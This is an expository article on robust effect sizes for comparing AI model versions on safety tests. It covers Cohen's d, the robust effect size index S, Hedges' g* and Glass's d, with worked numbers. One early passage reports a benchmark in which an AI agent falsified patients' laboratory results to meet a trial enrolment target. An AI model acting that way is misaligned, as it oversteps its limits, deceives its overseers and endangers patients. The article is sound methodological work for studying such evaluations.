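# Robust standardised effect sizes for comparing AI models on safety evaluations: M-estimation and the alternatives to Cohen's d

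## How two model versions are compared on a safety test, and what Cohen's d measures

An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how certain we can be that it exists. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used effect sizes to describe the gap between two groups, such as treated and untreated patients, and researchers who evaluate AI models have adopted the practice. When they score two versions of a model on the same safety test, they sometimes report the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average scores divided by a measure of how widely the scores vary. Statisticians call that measure of spread the standardiser because dividing by it removes the units.

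Cohen's d is simple to compute, but its usual interpretation assumes that the scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve and vary about equally in both groups. Safety scores often break both assumptions, since most responses may be harmless while a few are very bad. Several replacements exist, and people disagree about which to use, partly for statistical reasons and partly because they have different views of a safety test's purpose.

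### What a safety test produces

A safety test starts with a set of prompts. Some ask directly for something harmful, while others put the model in a situation where it might misbehave without being asked. The model responds to each prompt, and each response is scored by a classifier (a model trained to sort responses into categories such as safe and unsafe), by people following a written rubric, or by a judge model (a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses).

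A single study can use more than one of these. *SEDATE* (2026), a study of a method for making model outputs safer, scored every response with a cost model that returns a continuous harmfulness score, adjusted for response length. It also used a classifier, Llama Guard 3, to label every response safe or unsafe. To compare its method with the best competing one, it had a judge model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, choose between pairs of responses. Continuous scores, yes-or-no labels and preferences each call for different statistics.

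*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an AI agent works towards a performance target that it could reach by cheating. In one scenario, the agent must invite 50 patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualify, and one model rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others to let them in. Four judge models used a rubric to score the record of each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means an intentional violation. The researchers took the median of the judges' scores, leaving out any judge that would have graded itself, and reported the share of runs at 3 or above and the average severity. The share rose from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and average severity rose from 1.56 to 2.56.

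These numbers depend on the scorer as well as the model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with 12 different wordings of its instructions, and the harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. That range is wider than the gap between the two Grok versions. Two versions are therefore comparable only if the same judge scores both under the same instructions, whichever effect size is used.

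### Why researchers standardise

The simplest way to compare two model versions is to subtract one's average score from the other's. But safety tests use different scales. Li and colleagues' severity score runs from 0 to 5, and higher is worse. The human reviewers in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on safety training at OpenAI, used a scale from 0 to 3 on which higher is better. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean safer advice. A half-point gap means something different on each scale, so averaging the three gaps would produce a meaningless number. Researchers can put all three gaps in the same unit by making the scales run in the same direction and dividing each gap by the spread of scores on that test.

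Vandekar, Tao and Blume (2020), in *A Robust Effect Size Index*, say that a unitless effect size matters most in meta-analysis and in planning new tests. In meta-analysis, researchers pool results from studies that measured on different scales. In planning, they must decide how many observations to collect before anyone knows how the test's scores will behave, and a unitless guess at the effect is enough to work out a sample size. Delacre, Lakens and colleagues, in *Why Hedges' g∗s based on the non-pooled standard deviation should be reported*, note that people also use effect sizes to judge whether a difference matters in practice, but warn that an effect size alone cannot settle this because importance depends on costs and benefits outside the data.

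Standardised effects from different studies are also not always comparable, even though they share a unit. The textbook chapter *Effect Sizes*, by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, gives the example of two studies that both find a difference of half a point on a 7-point scale. If the standard deviation is 2 in one study and 1 in the other, the standardised effects are 0.25 and 0.5. The second effect looks twice as large, although the difference in points is the same.

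### Cohen's d, worked through

For example, a safety test might have 1,000 prompts and a judge that scores harmful responses 10 and all others 0. The old version of a model might score 10 on 120 prompts and the new version on 40.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, so the old version's mean is 1.2 and the new version's is 0.4. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For the old version, 120 scores lie 8.8 above the mean and 880 lie 1.2 below it, which gives (120 × 8.8² + 880 × 1.2²) / 1,000 = 10.56. The same calculation for the new version gives 3.84. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which puts it in the same units as the scores. It is 3.25 for the old version and 1.96 for the new one.

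Cohen's d needs one standard deviation, and there are two. The pooled standard deviation merges them by averaging the variances, with more weight for the larger group. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ scores and variances s₁² and s₂², then

pooled standard deviation = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) }

d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / pooled standard deviation

Each version has 1,000 scores, so the two variances get equal weight. The pooled variance is 7.2, and its square root is 2.68. Dividing the difference of 0.8 by 2.68 gives d = 0.30. (Sample variances strictly use n − 1 instead of n, but this doesn't change the rounded figures here.) If the judge had scored harmful responses as 1 instead of 10, the difference and the standard deviation would both be a tenth as large, and d would still be 0.30.

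Cohen's d is named after Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, who proposed treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. On that scale, 0.30 falls between small and medium. In *A Power Primer*, Cohen (1992) explained that he wanted a medium effect to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", a small effect to be noticeably smaller but not trivial, and a large effect to be as far above medium as small is below it. He wrote that the definitions were "made subjectively", and he meant them as rough conventions for researchers with no better basis for a guess. Their main use was in planning sample sizes. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, Cohen's table lists 393 observations per group for a small effect, 64 for a medium one and 26 for a large one. The same calculation gives roughly 175 prompts per version for an effect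 of 0.30, provided that each version gets its own separate prompts.

These thresholds are now used well outside behavioural science. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes software for comparing language models that reports d and lists 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as the conventional thresholds. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) treated a d above 0.5 as a substantial gap when they compared how varied three models' vocabularies were. In safety research, *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, used d to check a scoring method by measuring how far harm scores moved when responses were altered. These uses don't establish that the thresholds are meaningful for AI safety. In the example, d falls between small and medium, yet the new version produces two-thirds fewer harmful responses, or 80 fewer per thousand prompts, which a developer with millions of users would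 be unlikely to consider a small improvement.

People often translate d into the overlap between two bell curves, which can also mislead. For normal distributions with equal spread, a d of 0.30 would put about 62% of the new version's scores below the old version's mean. In the example, 96% of the new version's scores are below that mean, because every 0 is below 1.2. d also depends on the base rate. If harmful responses had fallen from 54% to 46% instead of from 12% to 4%, the raw gap would still be eight percentage points, but d would drop to 0.16 because scores vary more near an even split.

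Cohen's d can become very large when the scores in one group hardly vary. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of how worked examples in the prompt affect performance, one model's average score rose from 0.525 to 0.866, giving a d of 10.98 because the scores without examples were almost identical to one another. The researchers cautioned against treating the figure as precise. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a d of 4.37 for an experiment on GPT-4o that was repeated a month later. The eight runs in May averaged 1.176 on the main measure and all eight in June gave exactly 0, a change the researchers attributed to a silent model update. The pooled standard deviation used to calculate that d combines May's real spread with June's zero spread, so it doesn't describe the variation in either month.

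### M-estimation and the two meanings of "robust"

Much of the work on alternatives to Cohen's d draws on M-estimation. An M-estimator is an estimate found by maximising or minimising a sum with one term for each observation. (The M stands for "maximum likelihood-type".) It is often easier to find the estimate by solving the equation that holds at the best value.

The mean is an M-estimator. It is the value m that minimises the sum of squared distances to the scores, and at that value the plain distances above and below cancel out. For the old version this means 120(10 − m) + 880(0 − m) = 0, which gives m = 1.2. The median is also an M-estimator, but it minimises the sum of absolute distances. Moving m up slightly from 0 brings it closer to the 120 scores of 10 and takes it the same amount further from each of the 880 scores of 0, so the total distance grows and the median is 0. The new version's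 median is also 0, so the same data show a clear improvement in the mean and none in the median. Regression coefficients are M-estimators too. The family is attractive because a result that holds for M-estimators in general covers most of what an evaluator might want to estimate.

M-estimation is often classed as robust statistics, but "robust" has two easily confused meanings. A method is misspecification-robust if it stays valid when the model's assumptions, such as equal variances, are false. A method is outlier-resistant if a few extreme scores don't change the result much. The mean and the median are both M-estimators, but only the median is outlier-resistant.

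Unequal variance (heteroskedasticity) calls for a method that is robust to misspecification. In the example, one version's variance, 10.56, is nearly three times the other's, 3.84. With yes-or-no scoring, the variance follows from the rate of harmful responses, so two versions with different rates have different variances unless the rates are equally far above and below one half, such as 30% and 70%. The equal-variance assumption therefore fails in nearly every case where there is a difference to report. Delacre and colleagues point out that when the groups also differ in size, the pooled estimate of spread is weighted towards the larger group, which makes d too small or too large. Sometimes the difference in spread is itself of interest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares three OpenAI models on psychological safety, deliberately tested for unequal variance on the grounds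 that a model's consistency matters for safety apart from its average.

Outlier-resistant methods are needed when data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than in a normal distribution. Suppose the scale had no ceiling and one of the old version's harmful responses scored 1,000 instead of 10. The old version's mean would rise from 1.2 to 2.19, more than doubling the gap between the versions. But its variance would rise from 10.56 to about 1,007, and d would fall from 0.30 to 0.08. The measured improvement would shrink even though the old version had become worse. A misspecification-robust method would not prevent this, because it would correctly include the huge variance in the denominator. The old version's median would stay at 0 however extreme the score was, which would protect the estimate from a rare scoring error by the judge but also hide a real catastrophe.

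### Four positions on what to report

Vandekar and colleagues would report their robust effect size index. It is robust to misspecification of the statistical model, and it divides the difference by a standard deviation that remains valid when the two variances are unequal. No published safety evaluation appears to have used the index, so the case for it rests on statistical theory and simulation.

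Delacre and colleagues would keep the mean difference and change only the standardiser. They would divide by the square root of the unweighted average of the two variances, with a correction for small samples. A related proposal divides by the standard deviation of the old version alone.

Other statisticians would replace the mean and standard deviation with robust estimates, such as trimmed means and Huber estimators, so that a few extreme scores cannot determine the result.

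The remaining position is to drop the standardiser and report harmful-response rates, raw differences or rank-based measures of how often one version scores worse than the other. Lakens's chapter lends this some support by advising researchers to prefer unstandardised effects wherever possible.

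## The case for the robust effect size index

Cohen defined at least eight effect sizes, each for a different kind of analysis. His d applies to a difference between two means and his f² to multiple regression, while researchers with yes-or-no outcomes usually use some form of odds ratio. Vandekar and colleagues object that no common theory links these numbers. A safety team that scored the same responses on a continuous harm scale and with safe-or-unsafe labels would get two effect sizes it could not compare directly. Many of the older indices also do not accommodate covariates, which are other variables an analyst adjusts for, such as the topic of the prompt.

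The robust effect size index, S, is a single index that applies to any quantity an M-estimator can estimate. It comes from the statistic an analyst would already use to test whether a difference exists. That statistic is computed with a sandwich covariance, an estimate of variance that stays valid when the analyst's assumptions about variance are wrong. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to know which model version has the more variable scores, or even whether their variability differs.

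### From an estimating equation to the sandwich covariance

The derivation begins with an estimating equation, which averages one term per observation:

Ψ(θ) = (1/n) Σ ψ(θ; Wᵢ)

Wᵢ contains the score of response i and the version that produced it. θ is the set of parameters of the statistical model, and the estimate θ̂ is the value of θ that maximises Ψ. Vandekar and colleagues split θ into the target β, such as the difference between two versions, and nuisance parameters α, such as the overall level of the scores, which the model needs but which are not of interest themselves.

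If someone repeated the test with new prompts, θ̂ would come out slightly different. How different depends on two quantities. J is the curvature of Ψ at its peak (minus the expected second derivative), and a sharp peak pins the estimate down. K is the expected square of the slope that a single observation contributes, and noisy slopes move the peak about from sample to sample. In large samples, √n(θ̂ − θ) roughly follows a normal distribution with variance

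J⁻¹ K J⁻¹

With several parameters, J and K are matrices. Statisticians call the expression a sandwich because K sits between two copies of J⁻¹. When Ψ is the log-likelihood of a correct model, J equals K and the sandwich reduces to J⁻¹, the variance that standard software reports by default.

In the running example, suppose an analyst estimates the old version's mean by assuming that both versions have the pooled variance of 7.2, when the old version's variance is really 10.56. Under a normal model with the assumed variance, each score y contributes ψ = −(y − m)² / (2 × 7.2), where m is the mean. J is then 1/7.2, and K is the true variance divided by 7.2², or 10.56/51.84. The default formula, J⁻¹, gives 7.2, which is just the assumed variance. The sandwich gives the true variance, 7.2 × (10.56/51.84) × 7.2 = 10.56, because the assumed variance cancels out.

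### From the test statistic to S

The next step is the Wald statistic, which measures how far the estimate lies from a reference value β₀, relative to its precision:

T² = n(β̂ − β₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (β̂ − β₀)

Σ is the block of the sandwich covariance matrix for β. The value of β₀ is nearly always zero, meaning no difference. When β is a single number, T² is the square of the z statistic.

If the two versions don't differ, T² follows a chi-squared distribution whose average equals the number of target parameters, m₁. A real difference moves the distribution upwards by an amount called the noncentrality parameter, n(β − β₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (β − β₀). This amount grows in proportion to n, which is why a large enough test can make a trivial difference highly significant. Vandekar and colleagues divide it by n and take the square root:

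S = √{(β − β₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (β − β₀)}

S² is thus the noncentrality per observation, and it doesn't grow with the size of the test. For two means, the formula becomes

S = |μ₁ − μ₀| / √(σ₁²/π₁ + σ₀²/π₀)

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of all responses that come from each version. These shares make S depend on allocation, which matters for the choice between S and an unpooled d.

In the running example, each version supplies half of the 2,000 responses, so the expression under the root is 10.56/0.5 + 3.84/0.5 = 28.8, and S = 0.8/√28.8 = 0.149. Calculating S from the test statistic gives the same value. The standard error of the difference is √(10.56/1,000 + 3.84/1,000) = 0.12, so z = 0.8/0.12 = 6.67, and S = 6.67/√2,000 = 0.149. With a single target, S can also be signed, and here a positive value means that the old version scored worse.

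To convert S to d, an analyst multiplies it by √(1/π₁ + 1/π₀). With equal groups the multiplier is 2, and the result is 0.30, the same as Cohen's d for these data. When the groups are the same size, the two formulas agree in large samples however unequal the variances are, because the pooled variance is the average of the two variances. If an evaluator puts each prompt once to both versions and treats the responses as independent, S is therefore half of d, and using the sandwich variance estimator doesn't change the result.

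The sandwich estimator matters when the groups differ in size or when a regression includes other variables. In *RESI*, a paper on software for computing the index, Jones, Kang and Vandekar (2023) regress the health insurance charges of 1,338 Americans on variables including age, sex, region and body mass index. The default standard error for the age coefficient is 45.1 and the sandwich version is 40.2, which raises the test statistic from 4.89 to 5.48 and S from about 0.13 to 0.15.

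### The same responses in a logistic regression

The robust effect size index can be calculated for any statistical model, but its value can depend on the model chosen. The scores in the running example take only two values, so many analysts would fit a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a harmful response (the logarithm of the number of harmful responses divided by the number of harmless ones). The log-odds are log(120/880) = −1.99 for the old version and log(40/960) = −3.18 for the new one, a gap of 1.19. The standard error of the gap is √(1/120 + 1/880 + 1/40 + 1/960) = 0.188, which gives z = 6.29 and S = 0.141, compared with 0.149 from the means.

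Both values are correct, but the first standardises a difference in average scores and the second a difference in log-odds. In the published version of the software paper, *RESI*, Jones, Kang and Vandekar (2025) caution that the index depends on the modelling decisions behind the test statistic. The choice of covariates is one such decision, because S describes the effect of β with the covariates held fixed. A team that adjusts for prompt topic and a team that does not can therefore report different values from the same responses.

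The choice between linear and logistic models made little difference to S in two studies of memory in psychosis. Kang, Jones and colleagues (2023) fitted both models to each study in *Accurate Confidence and Bayesian Interval Estimation for Non-centrality Parameters and Effect Size*. In the first study, with 60 patients and 38 healthy people, S for the diagnosis was 0.44 in the logistic model and 0.46 in the linear one. In the second, with 66 patients and 64 healthy people, the values were 0.49 and 0.50, respectively.

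The agreement no longer holds when one group has very few events, which is what a successful safety intervention should produce. In the table, the old version stays at 120 harmful responses per 1,000 while the new version becomes progressively safer.

| Harmful responses per 1,000, new version | S from the difference in means | S from the difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.149 | 0.141 |
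| 20 | 0.200 | 0.173 |
| 10 | 0.229 | 0.175 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.109 |

As harmful responses become rarer, the index computed from the means keeps rising. The logistic index stops rising at around 10 harmful responses and then falls, so a new version with one harmful response per thousand appears to be a smaller improvement than one with 40. This happens because the standard error of the gap in log-odds, which depends mainly on one divided by the number of harmful responses, grows faster than the gap itself. Statisticians call this behaviour of Wald statistics the Hauck–Donner effect. At zero harmful responses, the logistic estimate is infinite and S is undefined. Evaluators using S for rare failures should therefore base it on rates or mean scores rather than the logistic version, even though the theory covers both.

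### Planning the size of a test

Because S comes from a test statistic, it leads directly to a sample size. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. For a Wald test it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with m₁ degrees of freedom and noncentrality nS² exceeds the significance threshold:

power = 1 − F(c; m₁, nS²)

F is the cumulative distribution function and c is the threshold, which is 3.84 for one target parameter at the 5% level. An 80% chance of detection requires nS² to be about 7.85. In the running example S² is 0.0222, so the test requires 7.85/0.0222, or about 353 responses in total. This is about 177 per version, close to the roughly 175 that Cohen's method gives for a d of 0.30.

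The formula needs only S, the number of target parameters and the significance level, so the same power curve applies to means, odds or survival times. A comparison of three versions has two target parameters, which raises the required noncentrality to about 9.63 and the total to 434 for the same S. The choice of statistical model still affects the total because it changes S. With the logistic value of 0.141, the two-version test would need about 397 responses. These totals assume independent responses, so repeated samples from the same prompt require the longitudinal version of the index.

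### Estimators and suggested marks

S is a property of the population, and Vandekar and colleagues estimate it from the observed statistic:

Ŝ = √max[0, (T² − m₁)/(n − m)]

Here m is the total number of parameters, including the nuisance ones. On average T² equals m₁ + nS², so the formula subtracts m₁ to remove the part expected when there is no effect. It sets negative results to zero because a square root needs a non-negative number. The original article printed m instead of m₁ in the numerator, which Vandekar, Tao and Blume corrected in an erratum (2020). In the running example, the error would change the estimate only from 0.147 to 0.146.

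The misprint can matter more in a small test. Suppose each version answers only 25 prompts, with 3 harmful responses from the old version and 1 from the new. The rates are still 12% and 4%, but T² falls to 1.11. The corrected formula gives 0.048 and the misprinted one gives 0.

Even when calculated with the correct formula, the truncated estimator differs greatly here from the signed estimator, z/√n, which is 0.149 for both the small and the large test. Jones and colleagues do not recommend either estimator for every purpose. The signed estimator is unbiased if the test statistic behaves as the theory assumes, and its sign shows which version did worse. The truncated estimator is biased but has a smaller mean squared error, and it also works when there are several target parameters and no single direction. For linear regression, Jones and colleagues also give formulas that use the t and F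 distributions to account for the variance being estimated. Anyone reporting a small safety test should say which estimator they used, since one value here is three times the other.

Vandekar and colleagues halve Cohen's thresholds, so an S of 0.1 is small, 0.25 is medium and 0.4 is large. The running example falls between small and medium. The halving assumes groups of equal size with equal variances, and the resulting thresholds are as subjective as Cohen's. Vandekar and colleagues say that meaningful ranges are specific to a field and should reflect what an effect would do in the population of interest. Nobody has worked out such ranges for harmful model outputs, so the thresholds are little help in judging whether an improvement is big enough to matter.

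S is easy to calculate with RESI, a free R package that adds S and a confidence interval to a fitted model's usual table of results. The package uses a sandwich covariance by default for most types of model. According to its manual, *Robust Effect Size Index (RESI) Estimation* (2026), it can also convert S to and from d, although the conversion to d is exact only when the variances are equal or the groups are the same size.

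### What the simulations found

Simulation is the main evidence that the estimator works. In their original article, Vandekar and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each of many settings, with sample sizes from 25 to 1,000, true values of S from 0 to 0.6, and errors whose variance changed with a covariate. The estimates were too high on average in small samples, but this bias was close to zero above 500 observations. At 25 observations, the standard error could be larger than S.

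Kang and colleagues simulated a design closer to a comparison of two model versions and got slightly different results. They put 30% of the observations in one group and, in some settings, gave that group nine times the variance of the other. With 50 observations, the estimates were too high when the true S was 0 and too low when it was 0.33, 0.66 or 1. An estimator that can't go negative will always be biased upward at zero. For other values, the two sets of simulations disagree on the direction of the bias, so there is no simple correction for a small test. More importantly, under unequal variances, the version of the estimator that assumes equal variances stayed heavily biased, while the sandwich version did not.

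Neither study used data as lopsided as many safety scores. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and a symmetric one has a skewness of 0. Vandekar and colleagues plotted bias results for errors with a skewness of 0.63. In the running example, the skewness is 2.3 for the old version's scores and 4.7 for the new version's. Kang and colleagues tested errors with a skewness of about 6.3, roughly that of yes-or-no scores with a harmful-response rate of 2.3%. With those errors, the sandwich estimator was biased in smaller samples, though the bias shrank towards zero as the samples grew to 500. Yes-or-no scores with a harmful-response rate of one in a thousand have a skewness of about 32, so these results are little help in working out how many responses such a test would need.

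### Confidence intervals for S

An effect size needs a confidence interval to show how precise it is, but the obvious way to calculate one for S turned out to be unreliable. S comes from the noncentrality of a chi-squared distribution, so this method finds the range of noncentralities that fit the observed T² and converts that range to S. Many packages calculate intervals for effect sizes this way, using either the chi-squared distribution or the closely related F distribution.

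Kang and colleagues showed why such intervals are often too narrow. The chi-squared distribution is correct only if the true variance of the scores is known, but analysts estimate it from the same data, which adds noise to T². When scores are normal with equal variances, the variance of T² is 2(m₁ + 2nS²) if the score variance is known, and estimating the score variance adds about 2(2m₁S² + nS⁴). With 2,000 observations, this increases the variance of T² by about 1% at S = 0.149 but 50% at S = 1. More data doesn't shrink that percentage, because both terms grow with n. The F distribution accounts for this noise, but not for the extra noise from a sandwich covariance or from group sizes that vary by chance.

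In their simulations, both kinds of 95% interval contained the true S less than 95% of the time when the researchers used the sandwich estimator under unequal variances. A bootstrap interval did better. The bootstrap resamples the data with replacement, recalculates S for each resample and takes the middle 95% of the results. Its coverage was close to 95% with symmetric errors, but with heavily skewed errors it approached 95% only in large samples.

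The bootstrap is slow because it refits the model perhaps a thousand times. Zhang, Muscatello and colleagues (2026) derived a formula to replace it in *Asymptotic Distribution of Robust Effect Size Index*. They treat S as a function of the model's parameters and the two matrices in the sandwich, then use a Taylor expansion to work out how errors in all of these affect S. For the running example, a calculation of this kind gives an interval of about 0.11 to 0.19, or 0.22 to 0.38 on the scale of d.

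The simulations covered linear models with normal errors, skewed errors and unequal variances, and logistic models with different event rates. The index had little bias and its intervals had reliable coverage in most of these settings. However, sandwich estimates became unstable in the logistic models when events were rare, which is the exception that matters most for safety. The most unbalanced logistic setting had an intercept of −2, which corresponds to an event rate of about 12% when the predictors are zero. The old version in the running example has about the same rate, and a well-trained model should have a much lower one.

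Zhang and colleagues also timed both methods on autism data. In a sample of 245 children, the formula took 0.41 seconds and the bootstrap took 21.73. In a sample of 20,094, they took 11 and 156 seconds. The two methods gave nearly identical intervals in the large sample, but the formula's were narrower in the small one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the formula may be more precise, since its coverage held up in simulation. But the intervals differed most for an age effect with an estimated S of 0, where the upper limit was 0.11 with the formula and 0.28 with the bootstrap. They also prove that the normal approximation fails for the unsigned index when the true S is zero. The signed index doesn't have this problem, so it is the better choice for comparing two model versions that may not differ.

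According to the package's change log, RESI's *NEWS* (2026), version 1.4.2 has since made a third method, based on a quadratic form, the default for linear and logistic models. Two teams that run the same analysis with different versions of the package can therefore get different intervals around the same S.

Zhang and colleagues also report that S had less bias and better coverage than Cohen's d when the data were skewed or the groups unbalanced. However, they define bias as the average gap between an estimate and S, and they state no separate target for d. When variances and group sizes both differ, the two indices estimate different quantities. If the old version in the running example supplied only 20% of the responses, with the same means and variances, d would be 0.35 in the population and S, converted to the scale of d, would be 0.26. An estimator that reliably found 0.35 would be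 estimating d well, but it would count as biased under their definition because it missed S. Vandekar and colleagues use "bias" in the same way when they compare the limit of pooled d with the value converted from S. The simulations support S for someone who already wants to know S, but they don't show which of the two quantities a safety report should contain.

Ordinary intervals for d assume normal scores and equal variances, so they can miss the population value of d too often when those assumptions are false. This is a good reason to use a bootstrap or sandwich-based interval for d, which doesn't require switching to S.

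### Extreme scores

When S is based on ordinary means, it is robust to misspecification but not resistant to outliers. In the running example, the single score of 1,000 that cut d from 0.30 to 0.08 also cuts S from 0.149 to 0.040. The z statistic falls from 6.67 to 1.78, below the usual threshold for significance.

In the general theory, S can standardise any M-estimator that meets mild mathematical conditions, including estimators that limit the influence of extreme scores. RESI now accepts regressions that use such estimators.

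## The case for a mean difference over an unpooled or baseline standard deviation

Delacre and colleagues change only the standardiser, so readers can interpret their measure much as they interpret Cohen's d. An evaluator can calculate it from each group's mean, variance and sample size.

Pooling makes sense if both groups have the same true variance, because both samples then estimate the same quantity and the larger one does so more precisely. If the true variances differ, there is no common variance to estimate. Researchers increasingly test for a difference with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference in means by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) and doesn't assume equal variances. If they then report Cohen's d alongside the test result, they are assuming equal variances after all.

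### The alternatives to pooling

Unpooled d takes the plain average of the two variances, whatever the group sizes:

unpooled d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √[(s₁² + s₂²) / 2]

In the running example the average is again 7.2, so unpooled d is also 0.30.

Hedges' g* is unpooled d with a correction for small samples, in which the uncorrected figure is too large on average. To a close approximation,

g* = unpooled d × [1 − 3/(4ν − 1)]

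ν = (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1)(s₁² + s₂²)² / [(n₂ − 1)s₁⁴ + (n₁ − 1)s₂⁴]

Here ν is the degrees of freedom, which grows with the number of responses. For the small test of 25 prompts per version, the sample variances are 11 and 4, so ν is about 39 and the correction lowers the estimate from 0.292 to 0.287. With 1,000 prompts per version, the correction makes no visible difference.

Glass's d divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of one group, usually the control group, because the treatment can't have affected that group's spread. When comparing two versions of a model, the old version is the natural control. Dividing by its standard deviation gives 0.8/3.25 = 0.25, while dividing by the new version's gives 0.8/1.96 = 0.41. Using the new version as the baseline thus raises the result by more than half, and the right baseline isn't always obvious, for example when the two models come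 from different companies.

The last alternative takes the group sizes into account. Shieh (2013), in *Confidence intervals and sample size calculations for the standardized mean difference*, studied a measure that Kulinskaya and Staudte had proposed in 2007:

Shieh's d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/q₁ + s₂²/q₂)

q₁ and q₂ are the two groups' shares of all observations. This is the formula for the robust effect size index, S, in a comparison of two means, except that Shieh's d keeps its sign. It also equals Welch's t divided by the square root of the total sample size. For the simplest comparison of two model versions, then, the robust index is an older measure under a new name. What Vandekar and colleagues added was the extension to other M-estimators.

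### Why the choice disappears with equal numbers

The factor that converts S to the scale of d, √(1/π₁ + 1/π₀), simplifies to 1/√(π₁π₀) because the two shares add up to 1. With the old version as group 1 and the new one as group 0, multiplying S by it gives

converted index = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √[π₁π₀(σ₁²/π₁ + σ₀²/π₀)] = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(π₀σ₁² + π₁σ₀²)

Each variance now has the other group's share as its weight. In large samples, the denominator of pooled d is √(π₁σ₁² + π₀σ₀²), which swaps these weights. If both shares are one half, both expressions become the square root of the plain average of the variances, so pooled d, unpooled d and the converted index are all equal.

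Aoki (2020) independently derived the converted index from Welch's t-test in *Effect sizes of the differences between means without assuming variance equality*, and called it e. Aoki's paper came out two months before Vandekar and colleagues'. The same quantity therefore appears in the literature as Shieh's d, S or e, on two different scales.

The measures give different values when one version has more scored responses than the other. A developer might have 4,000 scored responses from a released model and collect only 1,000 from its replacement. The table shows what happens to each measure in the running example when the rates of harmful responses stay at 12% and 4% and only the numbers of responses change.

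| Responses, old / new | Pooled d | Converted index | Unpooled d | Glass's d, old version's spread | Glass's d, new version's spread | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.149 |
| 4,000 / 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 / 4,000 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.105 |

With 4,000 old responses, the pooled variance is 0.8 × 10.56 + 0.2 × 3.84 = 9.22, which comes mostly from the old version. The converted index instead uses 0.2 × 10.56 + 0.8 × 3.84 = 5.18, where the new version contributes more. Reversing the split swaps the two results. Unpooled d always lies between them because its variance, 7.2, is the average of the other two.

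Aoki's simulations show the same thing. Aoki drew samples from two normal populations, the first with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the second with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. When the second sample grew from 10 observations to 20 and the first stayed at 10, the average e rose from 0.344 to 0.408 and the average pooled d fell from 0.355 to 0.303. The unpooled version changed little, from 0.355 to 0.346.

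A team that gives both versions the same number of prompts can therefore ignore most of this dispute. *Geometric standardized mean difference and its application to meta-analysis* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 37 studies of whether cognitive stimulation improves older adults' quality of life. The groups were nearly equal in size, but in 13 of the studies one group's standard deviation was more than twice the other's. Even so, replacing the pooled standard deviation with the unpooled one changed the overall effect only from 0.93 to 0.90.

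### What the simulations compared

Delacre and colleagues simulated 100,000 datasets for each of 1,008 scenarios. Groups had 20, 50 or 100 observations, and one group's standard deviation ranged from a tenth of the other's to ten times it. A quarter of the scenarios used normal scores. The rest used scores with a kurtosis of 95.75 and a skewness of −2.08, 0 or 6.32. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and is 0 for a normal distribution. Delacre and colleagues took the kurtosis value from a review of 1,567 distributions in psychology and education research, where only 1% had a higher kurtosis.

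They compared each estimator with its own population value, not with S, and divided the error by that value. With normal scores, every estimator was within 3% of its population value on average. The errors were larger with non-normal scores, and the estimators began to differ.

When the variances were equal but the group sizes differed, pooled Hedges' g (Cohen's d with a small-sample correction) did best. When the variances differed, g* did best overall. Shieh's d did about as well when the groups were similar in size but became more biased as the sizes diverged. Glass's d was sometimes better than both and sometimes much worse, depending on the group sizes, the spreads and the direction of the skew. Delacre and colleagues recommend g* as the default, always reported with a confidence interval, and provide an R package and a web calculator that compute both.

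The simulations support g* over Shieh's d and Glass's d. They don't show that g* beats pooled g when variances differ, because Delacre and colleagues left pooled g out of that comparison. The bias of pooled g looked small only because the same weights distort both its population value and its estimate. The case against pooled g is therefore that its population value, by definition, changes with the group sizes.

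Glass's d does better in one common safety comparison than these mixed results suggest. Delacre and colleagues explain that, for a positive difference, an estimator is more accurate when its standardiser tends to rise with the difference. In the running example, a sample that by chance includes extra harmful responses from the old version has both a larger gap and a larger old-version standard deviation, so the two errors partly cancel. In a large-sample approximation with 1,000 responses per version, the standard error is about 12% of the estimate for Glass's d with the old version's standard deviation, 14% for unpooled d, and 20% for Glass's d with the new version's standard deviation. The old version's standard deviation would lose this advantage if the new version were the more harmful one.

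The simulated data were extreme by the standards of psychology, but a very safe model's scores can be more extreme. Yes-or-no scores reach a kurtosis of 95.75 when about 1% of responses are harmful, and about 995 when 0.1% are. The samples were also small, and Delacre and colleagues warn that their results rank the estimators but do not show that any of them is accurate under such conditions.

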